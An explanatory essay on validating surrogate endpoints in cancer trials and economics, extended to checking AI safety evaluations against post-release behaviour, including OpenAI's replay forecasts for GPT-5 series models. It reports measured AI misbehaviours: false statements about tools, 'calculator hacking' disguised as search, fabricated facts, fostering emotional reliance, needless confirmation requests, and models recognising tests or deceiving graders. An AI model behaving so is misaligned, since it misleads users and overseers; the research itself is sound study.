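Many women with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon then finds no cancer left, which doctors call a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients that tested this response as a surrogate for event-free survival, roughly the time until the cancer returns or worsens or the patient dies. Patients with a complete response had these events at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But the trial-level R² was 0.03 (confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so a treatment's effect on the complete response rate gave almost no indication of its effect on event-free survival.

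A hazard ratio of 0.44 could mean that 20% of patients with a complete response relapse within some period, compared with 40% of the rest. Suppose a new drug raises the rate of complete response from 20% to 30%, and that the response itself causes the whole difference in relapse. The overall relapse rate then falls from 36% to 34%, a difference that most trials would miss. The association may therefore be weak partly because some trials barely changed the response rate.

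Treatment after surgery can also hide a real effect. A doctor who finds remaining cancer may prescribe stronger drugs, and if these work, the group with fewer complete responses can end up doing as well as the other group. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls this arguably the most important reason why individual-level and trial-level results differ. Such treatment can erase the trial-level association even for a perfect surrogate. AI developers do something similar when they respond to a poor evaluation score by adding safeguards before release.

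Critics objected that the analysis contained only 12 trials, compared very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer. Some concluded that the individual-level association should be enough, but that does not follow, because weak trial-level evidence leaves the trial-level question open. The FDA accepts complete response for accelerated approval but requires longer-term results for full approval.

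Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, was a much better surrogate for overall survival in women whose early breast cancer had high levels of the protein HER2. Eight trials with 21,480 patients tested drugs against HER2 after surgery. The correlation between disease-free and overall survival was 0.90 among patients, and the trial-level R² was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00). That R² excludes one outlying trial, which raises it somewhat. Disease-free survival gives results much sooner, because a fifth of patients had relapsed or died after about six years, but it took 13 years for a fifth to die.

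### How large an effect on the surrogate is enough

A doctor can't tell from either R² figure whether a particular new drug will help. Molenberghs and colleagues show that if all the relationships were known exactly, the variance left in the predicted benefit would be (1 − R²) times its original value. The width of the prediction scales with the square root of the variance, so an R² of 0.85 narrows it by 61% and an R² of 0.5 by only 29%. Real predictions are less precise because researchers must estimate both the line and the new drug's effect on the surrogate.

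The surrogate threshold effect, which Burzykowski and Buyse introduced, turns this uncertainty into a practical rule. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the prediction interval for the effect on the final outcome excludes zero. Suppose past trials show that a drug's effect on survival is 0.8 times its effect on progression, with both measured as logarithms of hazard ratios, and that a prediction for a new trial has a standard error of 0.1. The threshold is the value of α at which

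0.8α − 1.96 × 0.1 = 0

which gives α = 0.245, or a 22% cut in the rate of progression. A drug that cuts progression by 15% would probably lengthen survival, but the surrogate could not establish that. If the standard error were 0.2, the drug would have to cut progression by 39%. A surrogate with a respectable R² can therefore be useless in practice if no available drug reaches its threshold.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of treatments, has built these ideas into a formal procedure. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) first grades how reliable the validation study is, including whether it collected its trials systematically and kept to similar diseases and treatments. If reliability is low, IQWiG draws no conclusion about the final outcome, however strong the correlation. If it is high, the correlation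 R between the effects decides what happens next:

- At 0.85 or above, the surrogate is valid.
- At 0.7 or below, the surrogate is invalid.
- Between these values its validity is unclear, and the threshold effect decides. IQWiG accepts proof of a benefit only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the new drug's effect on the surrogate lies beyond the threshold. If only the 80% interval does, it speaks of an "indication".

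These cut-offs are for R, and the equivalents for R² are about 0.72 and 0.49. According to a footnote in IQWiG's document, meeting the upper cut-off requires the lower confidence limit of R, not just the estimate, to reach 0.85. *Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Advanced Solid Tumors* (Ciani, Cantrell and Davis, 2014) applies the same rule, and calls a correlation low only if the upper confidence limit is 0.7 or less. Under this rule, even the HER2 result falls into the unclear middle range, because its lower confidence limit of 0.67 for R² corresponds to an R of 0.82.

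The cut-offs are conventions. IQWiG acknowledges that no threshold has general acceptance, and some statisticians have proposed 0.9.

### How validation lapses

Progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer was a surrogate that easily cleared the correlation cut-off. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports a trial-level R² of 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) from 10 trials with 1,744 patients. At the time, patients whose cancer progressed could receive only fluorouracil-based treatments. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found an R² of 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68). The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

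Better treatments after progression are one plausible cause. When little can be done for a patient whose cancer has progressed, delaying progression usually delays death. Once several effective drugs are available, survival depends much more on what happens after progression. The trials also differed. Ciani and colleagues note that some of the favourable colorectal results came from a narrow set of comparisons, such as fluorouracil plus leucovorin against fluorouracil alone.

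The newer figure is in line with other published estimates. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) reviews 18 articles on colorectal cancer and gives a median R² of 0.55 for progression-free survival in metastatic disease, and 0.33 for tumour response. Disease-free survival remained a strong surrogate in earlier-stage colon cancer (median R² 0.92). The review recommends testing these surrogates again, particularly for immunotherapy.

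A validation result therefore needs to state its date as well as the disease and type of treatment. An evaluation that predicted the behaviour of one generation of AI models could likewise stop being predictive once developers change how they train models or what they do after the test.

### What a few trials can prove

An R² from a handful of trials is also much less certain than it looks. The standard calculation for a correlation r from n trials, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the two limits back. For an observed correlation of 0.9 it gives:

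| Number of trials | 95% confidence interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 86 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

With 10 trials, an observed correlation of 0.9 is compatible with both a surrogate that IQWiG would reject and one that is nearly perfect. Raising the lower confidence limit to 0.85 requires 86 trials at that correlation, or about 15 if the observed correlation is 0.95. The calculation treats each trial's effects as exact, so it will usually understate the uncertainty.

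The threshold effect makes better use of scarce data, but scarcity remains a problem. In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, Buch and Schönstein (2025) simulated a surrogate whose effects correlated strongly with effects on survival. With five trials of 1,000 patients each and a drug that cut the rates of progression and death by 30%, the surrogate met IQWiG's standard of proof only about 40% of the time. Exceeding 80% required a drug that halved both rates. Buch and Schönstein suggest looser rules, which would benefit their employer, the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, but their arithmetic agrees with the table above.

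A lack of data can also lead people to dismiss a good surrogate because one trial improved it without detectably reducing deaths. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* reports simulations of cancer screening trials in which the number of advanced cancers was a valid surrogate for deaths. The trials detected an effect on advanced cancers 76% of the time but an effect on deaths only 37% of the time, so many would have shown an improvement in the surrogate alone.

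### How many surrogates in use have this support

Few surrogates have been shown, at least in published work, to correlate strongly with outcomes across trials. A team led by the epidemiologist Joshua Wallach examined 37 surrogates from the FDA's table that companies use in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) reports that 22 of them (59%) had no published meta-analysis of trials linking effects on the surrogate to effects on any clinical outcome. For the other 15, the team found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 pairs of surrogate and outcome. A correlation or an R² was available for 59 of these pairs, and 10 of the 59 met the team's threshold for high strength, a correlation of 0.85, in at least one analysis.

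A surrogate may still be valid if no meta-analysis has tested it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA also considers biological mechanism, population studies and its own analyses of trial data. Jordan (2024) reports in *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* that Wallach wants the agency to summarise the evidence for each surrogate listed in its table, or to state that no studies exist. The Federation wants public bodies to pay for validation, because a company whose drug is already on sale has little reason to fund a study that might discredit the surrogate used to approve it.

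Cancer researchers have run more of these studies, often with disappointing results. Walia, Haslam and Prasad (2022), in *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology*, found 15 analyses by the FDA, only one of which showed a strong correlation with overall survival. That analysis tested event-free survival in acute myeloid leukaemia and found a correlation of 0.93 across eight trials. Fisher's calculation gives an interval from 0.65 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be much weaker. Five of the 15 analyses measured only individual-level associations. Walia and colleagues also cite a wider review in which 11% of 78 validation studies reported a high correlation with survival.

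One of the FDA analyses shows that two surrogates can agree closely with each other and still be poor predictors of survival. Across 14 trials in advanced lung cancer, effects on tumour response and effects on progression-free survival had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation with effects on overall survival was only 0.30 for tumour response and 0.28 for progression-free survival. An AI developer who checks one benchmark against another could similarly mistake their agreement for evidence that they predict actual safety.

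Other countries' records are similar. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* covers 73 approved uses of cancer drugs with no documented survival benefit. It found no study of the surrogate for 35 of them. For the other 38, the surrogate's correlation with survival was high in 10, medium in seven and low in 21. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined selected cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that advises Britain's health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals relied on 37 possible surrogates and reported a measure of association for six. One appraisal supported pathological complete response with hazard ratios for individual patients. In the breast cancer trials, the same kind of evidence coexisted with an R² of 0.03.

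### The data that validation needs

Most of these failures began before anyone calculated an R², because the trials had not recorded the right data. Someone planning to validate a surrogate, in medicine or elsewhere, should check for the following.

1. Randomised comparisons. Observational data leave room for confounding, as *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* points out. The nearest equivalent for an AI safety technique would be pairs of models that differ only in whether they received it.

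2. Both measurements in every trial, with the same definitions and timing. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* collected 57 trials, and only 14 had reported the surrogate consistently at the time the researchers needed.

3. Individual records as well as trial averages, so that researchers can estimate the individual-level and trial-level associations separately.

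4. Enough trials. Ten can expose a very poor surrogate, but they can confirm only an exceptionally good one.

5. A wide spread of effects, including treatments that hardly changed the surrogate. When Buyse and colleagues simulated 10 trials with similar effects, their full model failed to produce an estimate in more than half of the runs.

6. All the eligible trials, including unpublished ones. Thirteen of the 15 FDA analyses used only trials that companies had submitted to the agency, which may have had more favourable results than the rest.

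7. A record of what people did after they saw the surrogate. In the screening review, 42 of the 57 trials gave no information on whether the groups differed in the cancer treatment they were offered or in how well they followed it. For an AI model, the record would include any safeguard that the developer added because of a test score.

8. A defined range of use. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* recommends separate validation for each class of drug and each stage in the sequence of treatments. Data from a mixture of treatments should at least include a check on whether the relationship differs between them.

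9. Some trials held back to test the prediction. Buyse and colleagues used their two large ovarian trials to predict the effects on survival in the two small ones. They predicted 0.17 and 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, and the trials had found 0.14 and 0.03. The predictions were close, but neither differed significantly from zero, so they could not have shown that the drug worked.

10. A date for repeating the analysis, and an earlier one if a new kind of treatment arrives first.

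## Forecasting long-term effects from several short-term measures

Economists rarely have the many past trials that a trial-level R² requires. A government that starts a job-training programme may want to know its effect on employment over the next decade, which no single early measurement captures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term measures into one forecast of the final outcome, using ordinary past records to estimate how much weight to give each measure.

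### How the index works

The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and how each participant did on several short-term measures, but it is too recent to include the final outcome. The second contains past data on different people, with the same short-term measures and the final outcome. It does not need to record who received any treatment.

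Suppose a city wants to know whether tutoring ten-year-olds makes them more likely to finish school at 18.

1. An analyst takes the records of former pupils and fits a formula that predicts who finished school. Suppose the percentage chance of finishing turns out to be 50 + 0.5 × test mark − 1 × days absent.
2. The analyst applies the formula to every child in the tutoring experiment, which gives each child a forecast called the surrogate index. The tutored children have an average mark of 66 and 8 days absent, so their average index is 50 + 33 − 8 = 75%. The other children average 60 marks and 10 days absent, which gives 50 + 30 − 10 = 70%.
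3. The analyst subtracts one average from the other. The forecast is that tutoring raises the chance of finishing school by 5 percentage points, 3 through better marks and 2 through better attendance.

Using several measures helps because each can capture a route to the long-term outcome that the others miss. In an example from Athey and colleagues, an advertiser uses clicks as a surrogate for purchases. If past advertisements were informative, clicks predicted purchases well. But a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so a forecast based on clicks alone would be far too high. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. Athey and colleagues suggest that several tests can similarly limit the damage from "teaching to the test".

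### What has to be true

The forecast is correct on average if three assumptions hold. In symbols, Z is the treatment, S is the set of short-term measures, X is a person's background before treatment and T is the final outcome. S(1) and T(1) are the values a person would have with the treatment, and S(0) and T(0) are the values without it. P is E for people in the experiment and O for people in the past records.

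- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same background, who receives the treatment is unrelated to how they would do with or without it. In symbols, Z ⊥ (S(0), S(1), T(0), T(1)) | X, P = E. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: once the analyst knows the short-term measures and the background, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. In symbols, f(T | S, X, Z, P = E) = f(T | S, X, P = E). This is Prentice's fourth criterion applied to a whole set of measures. In practice it means that the treatment acts only through the measured variables and that no hidden factor affects both them and the outcome.
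- Comparability: the link between the short-term measures and the outcome is the same in both datasets, so f(T | S, X, P = E) = f(T | S, X, P = O). The past records must also cover the full range of people and measurements that appear in the experiment.

The surrogate index is then h(s, x) = E[T | S = s, X = x, P = O], and in a simple randomised experiment the forecast effect is

E[h(S, X) | Z = 1, P = E] − E[h(S, X) | Z = 0, P = E]

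In the tutoring example, the forecast stays at +5 points even if an assumption fails. Suppose the extra lessons also exhaust the children, and this unmeasured exhaustion lowers the chance of finishing school by 6 points. The true effect is then −1 point. If instead schools have made their tests easier since the past records began, and each extra mark now adds only 0.2 points, the true effect is +3.2 points.

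The analyst would not notice either error, because the two datasets cannot test the assumptions. Checking surrogacy requires data on both the treatment and the final outcome for the same people. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) warns that treatments commonly bypass the surrogate, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) shows a clear violation in real data.

### A first test in California

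Athey and colleagues tried the index on GAIN, a 1980s programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. Investigators had randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group, and employment records covered the next 36 quarters. In Riverside, GAIN raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to forecast them. They fitted the formula to data on 13,725 people at three other sites, ignoring who had received the programme there, and then applied it to Riverside's early data.

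| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

GAIN's effect was large at first and then faded, so projecting the first six quarters forward would have given nearly twice the true figure. The index came close to the true figure after six quarters. Its standard error was 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the direct nine-year estimate.

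Athey and colleagues also used the full data to test the assumptions. The surrogacy assumption failed with three or fewer quarters of data but passed with six. The comparability assumption failed even with six, because people in Riverside went on to work slightly less than similar people elsewhere. The forecast was probably still accurate because a gap that affects both arms equally cancels out when one arm is subtracted from the other.

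Most real uses would be harder, because here the first six quarters were part of the nine-year average and the past records came from the same programme in the same state. The result also depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, six quarters of data could only narrow the effect to between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

### Nine long-run trials

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reports a broader test, based on nine randomised trials from development economics with 5 to 20 years of follow-up. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan.

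For each outcome, Bernard and colleagues first calculated the true long-run effect from the trial. They then hid the trial's long-run results and forecast them from earlier surveys, using the control group as the past records. They tried five ways of fitting the formula, from a regression on the single best measure to machine learning, and compared 743 forecasts with the real results. They divided each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD) in the control group to put incomes, school grades and other outcomes on one scale.

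Every method's forecasts were too low on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 SD. The average true effect was 0.105 SD, so the index's forecast was typically little more than half the true effect. The forecasts were also more precise, with standard errors averaging 52% of those from the long-run trials. A direct trial would need nearly four times as many people to gain that much precision. But an effect is no easier to detect when the estimate and its standard error both shrink by about half.

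Errors in individual forecasts could be much larger than the average error. Bernard and colleagues' own method keeps any measure that predicts either the outcome or the treatment. Its forecasts were typically off by 0.102 SD, which is about as large as the average effect.

Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations for the low forecasts. The more convincing one is that the surveys didn't measure some of the ways the treatments worked. The other is that the formulas pulled individual forecasts towards the average, but that alone need not bias the estimated effect. In the tutoring example, every child either finishes school or doesn't, while the forecasts cluster around 70% or 75%, yet the forecast difference between the groups can still be right.

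Bernard and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well a formula predicted individuals' outcomes and how biased its estimates of treatment effects were. The correlation between individuals' forecast and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92. A formula can, for example, predict income very well from family background and still miss the effect of a cash grant. Errors seemed larger for complicated programmes than for simple ones (0.107 against 0.059 SD), but with only 16 treatments the difference could be due to chance.

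Longer-range forecasts were not clearly more biased either. In a follow-up for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Bernard used eight of the trials and found that random error grew gradually over horizons of 1 to 20 years.

The method may work less well in practice than it did in the nine trials. Researchers tend to fund long follow-ups when the early effects are large and look likely to last, which makes forecasting easier. Using each trial's own control group also largely removed the comparability problem that a real user would face in full. On the other hand, nobody had designed the surveys with the index in mind, and a researcher who planned for it could measure more of the routes by which a treatment affects the long-term outcome.

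### When the forecast is a lower bound

Bernard and colleagues suggest reading the forecast as a lower bound on a treatment's benefit. Deworming, for instance, might raise adult income partly through schooling, which surveys measure, and partly through social and emotional skills, which they may not. If both routes help, a forecast based on schooling alone leaves out part of the benefit, so the true effect should be larger.

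This reasoning fails when a treatment does harm through an unmeasured route. This happened in CAST, where anyone forecasting from the drop in extra heartbeats would have predicted fewer deaths.

The forecast can also be too high when the past records overstate an early measure's effect on the long-term outcome. Children from wealthier homes are more likely to attend high school and to go to university, so a formula that ignores wealth attributes some of wealth's effect to high school. In the nine trials, leaving out background characteristics raised the forecasts slightly, which offset part of the usual underestimate. Bernard and colleagues advise against relying on the two errors to cancel. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases where the common cause is unmeasured.

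*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes another way to overestimate long-term effects. If a company later gives its most promising customers more discounts and support, the gains from that spending look in past records like results of the customers' early behaviour. The forecast for a new treatment is then too large.

Even in the nine trials, the lower bound held only on average. The bias of Bernard and colleagues' method had a mean of −0.05 SD and a standard deviation of 0.089. If the biases were normally distributed, more than a quarter of the forecasts would have been too high. If a treatment is harmful, a forecast that shrinks towards zero also understates the harm, which is the wrong direction to err in safety work.

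### Choosing the surrogate before the trial

The index depends partly on people's backgrounds, which the treatment cannot change, and regulators generally do not accept trial endpoints of that kind. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) instead look for a formula that uses only measurements taken after treatment.

Their most successful method starts with the same forecast of the outcome as the index. It then models the treatment's effect on the short-term measures directly, using earlier data such as a small preliminary trial, and simulates each person's measurements with and without treatment. Finally, it chooses the formula f(S) that minimises

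E[(τ_T(X) − τ_f(X))²]

where τ_T(X) is the forecast effect on the final outcome for people with background X and τ_f(X) is the effect on the formula's score. An ordinary regression can give a lot of weight to a measure that predicts the outcome but doesn't respond to the treatment. This method favours measures that the treatment changes.

Margueritte and colleagues tested their method on a trial of early support for premature babies, using measures of development up to 24 months to forecast IQ at 36 months. They fitted the formula on 70% of the children and tested it on the rest, where the true effect was 6.47 IQ points. Their method estimated 5.49 points, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 8.03. The simplest version of the surrogate index gave 4.79 (−0.06 to 9.59). The intervals overlap too much to establish which method is better, and the forecast reached only a year ahead. Their method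 also still relies on the surrogacy assumption, so it cannot recover an effect that bypasses every short-term measure.

*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2025) drops that assumption by treating the index as one more candidate surrogate and calculating its trial-level association. This again requires many trials with recorded outcomes. Stijven and Gilbert use antibody measurements in COVID-19 vaccine trials as their example, and caution that a good result would not extend to vaccines that work differently or to new variants of the virus.

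### The past records that AI safety would need

Online platforms face a similar problem, since they run thousands of short experiments a year but care about what users do months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought early effects rarely reverse. At Netflix, for example, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

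The exceptions often involved the quality of content. Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Sigerson and colleagues think chatbot developers may face the same forecasting problem when they adjust a model or its instructions.

A developer may want to know whether a safeguard reduces unhealthy emotional reliance on a chatbot after a year. It would need records of many earlier users' backgrounds, behaviour in the first month and reliance a year later. It could then give the safeguard to a random half of new users, observe both groups for a month and forecast their reliance at one year. A safeguard that only taught the chatbot to avoid emotional words might improve the early measures without helping users, so the records should include measures that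 don't depend on the chatbot's wording, such as hours of use and time spent with friends.

Forecasting harm from evaluation scores is harder, because each released model would add only one data point. A new model may also score outside the range of all earlier models, or have learned to recognise the tests, and either would make its scores hard to compare with theirs. For catastrophes, there would be no past outcomes from which to estimate the relationship between scores and harm.

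Ordinary records would not be enough to check the forecasts. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, because observational records mix the effect of early behaviour with the traits of the people who behave that way. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, forecasts from observational data were sometimes wrong even about the direction of the effect. An AI developer could start building better records by keeping a random group of users on the old version of a safeguard for a year, where that is safe, and recording the harm under both versions.

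## Checking AI evaluation scores against behaviour after release

Developers can compare how often a model misbehaves in tests with how often it misbehaves after release. Such misbehaviour is common enough to count, so the medical method of validation can work here. Keeping some users on an old safeguard for a year would produce excellent data, but this comparison is simpler and can be done much sooner.

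Few designers of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts, have checked their scores against behaviour after release. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* covers 210 benchmarks and finds that few have scores calibrated against anything outside the test. In 79% of the 210, the main result is the share of prompts that a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, 68% test single exchanges, and 81% cover only risks that people have already described.

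The review suggests a partial remedy, which is to weight each score by how often the subject comes up in real use:

estimated rate of bad responses = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries on the subject

Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. In a public collection of conversations, hate came up nearly three times as often as self-harm. Combining the failure rates with how often each topic comes up gives an estimate of about 1 bad response per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate, a much larger gap than the refusal rates suggest. This estimate assumes that the model fails as often on real requests as on test prompts, which can only be checked with real traffic.

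### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI compared pre-release predictions of model safety with real traffic.

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
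3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of behaviours to track.
4. Have an AI grader label every reply for each behaviour. The share of replies with the label is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

The sample reflects what people ordinarily ask, and models classify replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as they do real ones.

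Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. They tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, help with violent crime, and false statements about what a tool did. They made 60 forecasts, 20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and used the first release, GPT-5, only as a source of old conversations.

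Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a blind test, because the team made the others after the outcomes were known. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were still blind, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

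### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

The simulation also did well at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with a set of hard test prompts that OpenAI uses in its launch decisions. These prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and they cover nine kinds of forbidden content. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the hard prompts.

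That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models ever gave a bad response to the prompts, so the prompts could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7. The comparison also covers only large changes, and a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16.

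The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied greatly in quality. The table gives some of the best and worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
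| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation detected a threefold rise in false statements about tools, which would have been a useful warning, but it did not detect a similar rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This happened at 21 times the forecast rate.

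Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the predicted rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number with the behaviour. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test found no evidence that it beat the forecast (p-value = 0.66). The score gives common behaviours the most weight, so the simulation's success on tools and its failure on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking made its average slightly worse than the forecast's.

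Most rates changed little between the two models, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. The simulation came closer than that forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A safety team most needs to know about these large changes, but again, nobody could have picked out this subset in advance.

The evidence that the simulation gives better estimates than the hard prompts is also less firm than it first looks. The simulation's forecasts from before the release were not significantly better than the hard prompts' estimates (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts were significantly better (p = 0.006), but Williams and colleagues then found a mistake that had weakened the hard prompts' estimates, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They don't treat that last result as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

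Most of the largest errors came from the replay. The team checked this by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced the real rates but often did not. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the software that it suspects caused the mismatch, but the change can only be tested on forecasts for later releases.

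Replaying is hardest when a model acts through tools, because its next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. When it had the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A realistic replay should give better forecasts, but Williams and colleagues report no outcomes for GPT-5.5, the model they forecast this way.

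### The study by medical standards

The correlation of 0.91 compares the levels of different behaviours, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the similar-looking figures that validate surrogates in medicine. Because some behaviours are always common and others always rare, anyone who knows that ChatGPT fabricates facts far more often than it praises extremists can get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model.

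In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5.2's old rates predict GPT-5.4's actual rates almost as well, with a correlation of 0.87.

Comparing predicted changes with actual changes is closer to what a medical statistician would want. Across the 20 behaviours, the correlation between predicted and actual changes from GPT-5.2's rates is 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.71 (using Fisher's transformation). Leaving out calculator hacking raises the correlation to 0.73, so one poor prediction accounts for much of the weakness. Both correlations are probably a little too high, because any chance error in GPT-5.2's rates affects both the predicted and actual changes.

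All 20 changes come from one release, so even this is not a trial-level association. Validating the forecast for a particular behaviour would require following that behaviour across many releases. Four releases give only three changes, which are too few to calculate an interval with Fisher's method.

An accurate forecast for a whole release doesn't show whether one safety technique helped. To find out, a developer could replay the same conversations with two versions of a model that differ only in the technique, then give each version to a random half of users. The replays would give the technique's predicted effect, and the split release would give its actual effect. A few dozen such experiments would be enough for a useful estimate of the trial-level R².

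The choice of outcome is another weakness, because the same AI grader, based on GPT-5, labels both the replayed conversations and the real ones. If it overlooks some kind of deception, both rates omit it and the forecast still looks accurate. For several behaviours the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, so it could miss a model that deceives users without writing down its intention. The eye trial also used one test as both surrogate and outcome, but that test measured vision, which matters to patients in itself, whereas a label for "encouraging emotional reliance" does not establish that any user became dependent.

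The result also depends on when behaviour is measured. Many behaviours varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next, perhaps because OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions after launch. The team had fixed its measurement period for GPT-5.4 in advance, from day 7 to day 21 after release, so it could not choose a favourable fortnight, but a forecast that is accurate for those two weeks may not hold for the following month.

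Finally, the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages, which excludes most of the gravest ones.

### The same method with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether a public dataset, WildChat, could replace it. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 behaviours with the rates in real traffic.

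The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The correlation also pools different behaviours, so it is more informative to rank the models separately for each behaviour and compare the rankings by WildChat rate and by real rate. The rank correlation averaged 0.57, so the public data helps identify which models are worse. With only five models, though, the ranking for any single behaviour is unreliable. Williams and colleagues found that comparing WildChat rates correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

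For the six behaviours most connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. A few extreme misses probably account for that figure, because Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of only 3.6-fold for a group of eight behaviours that includes these six. The forecasts were poor because most of the sampled conversations were short. Two-thirds contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

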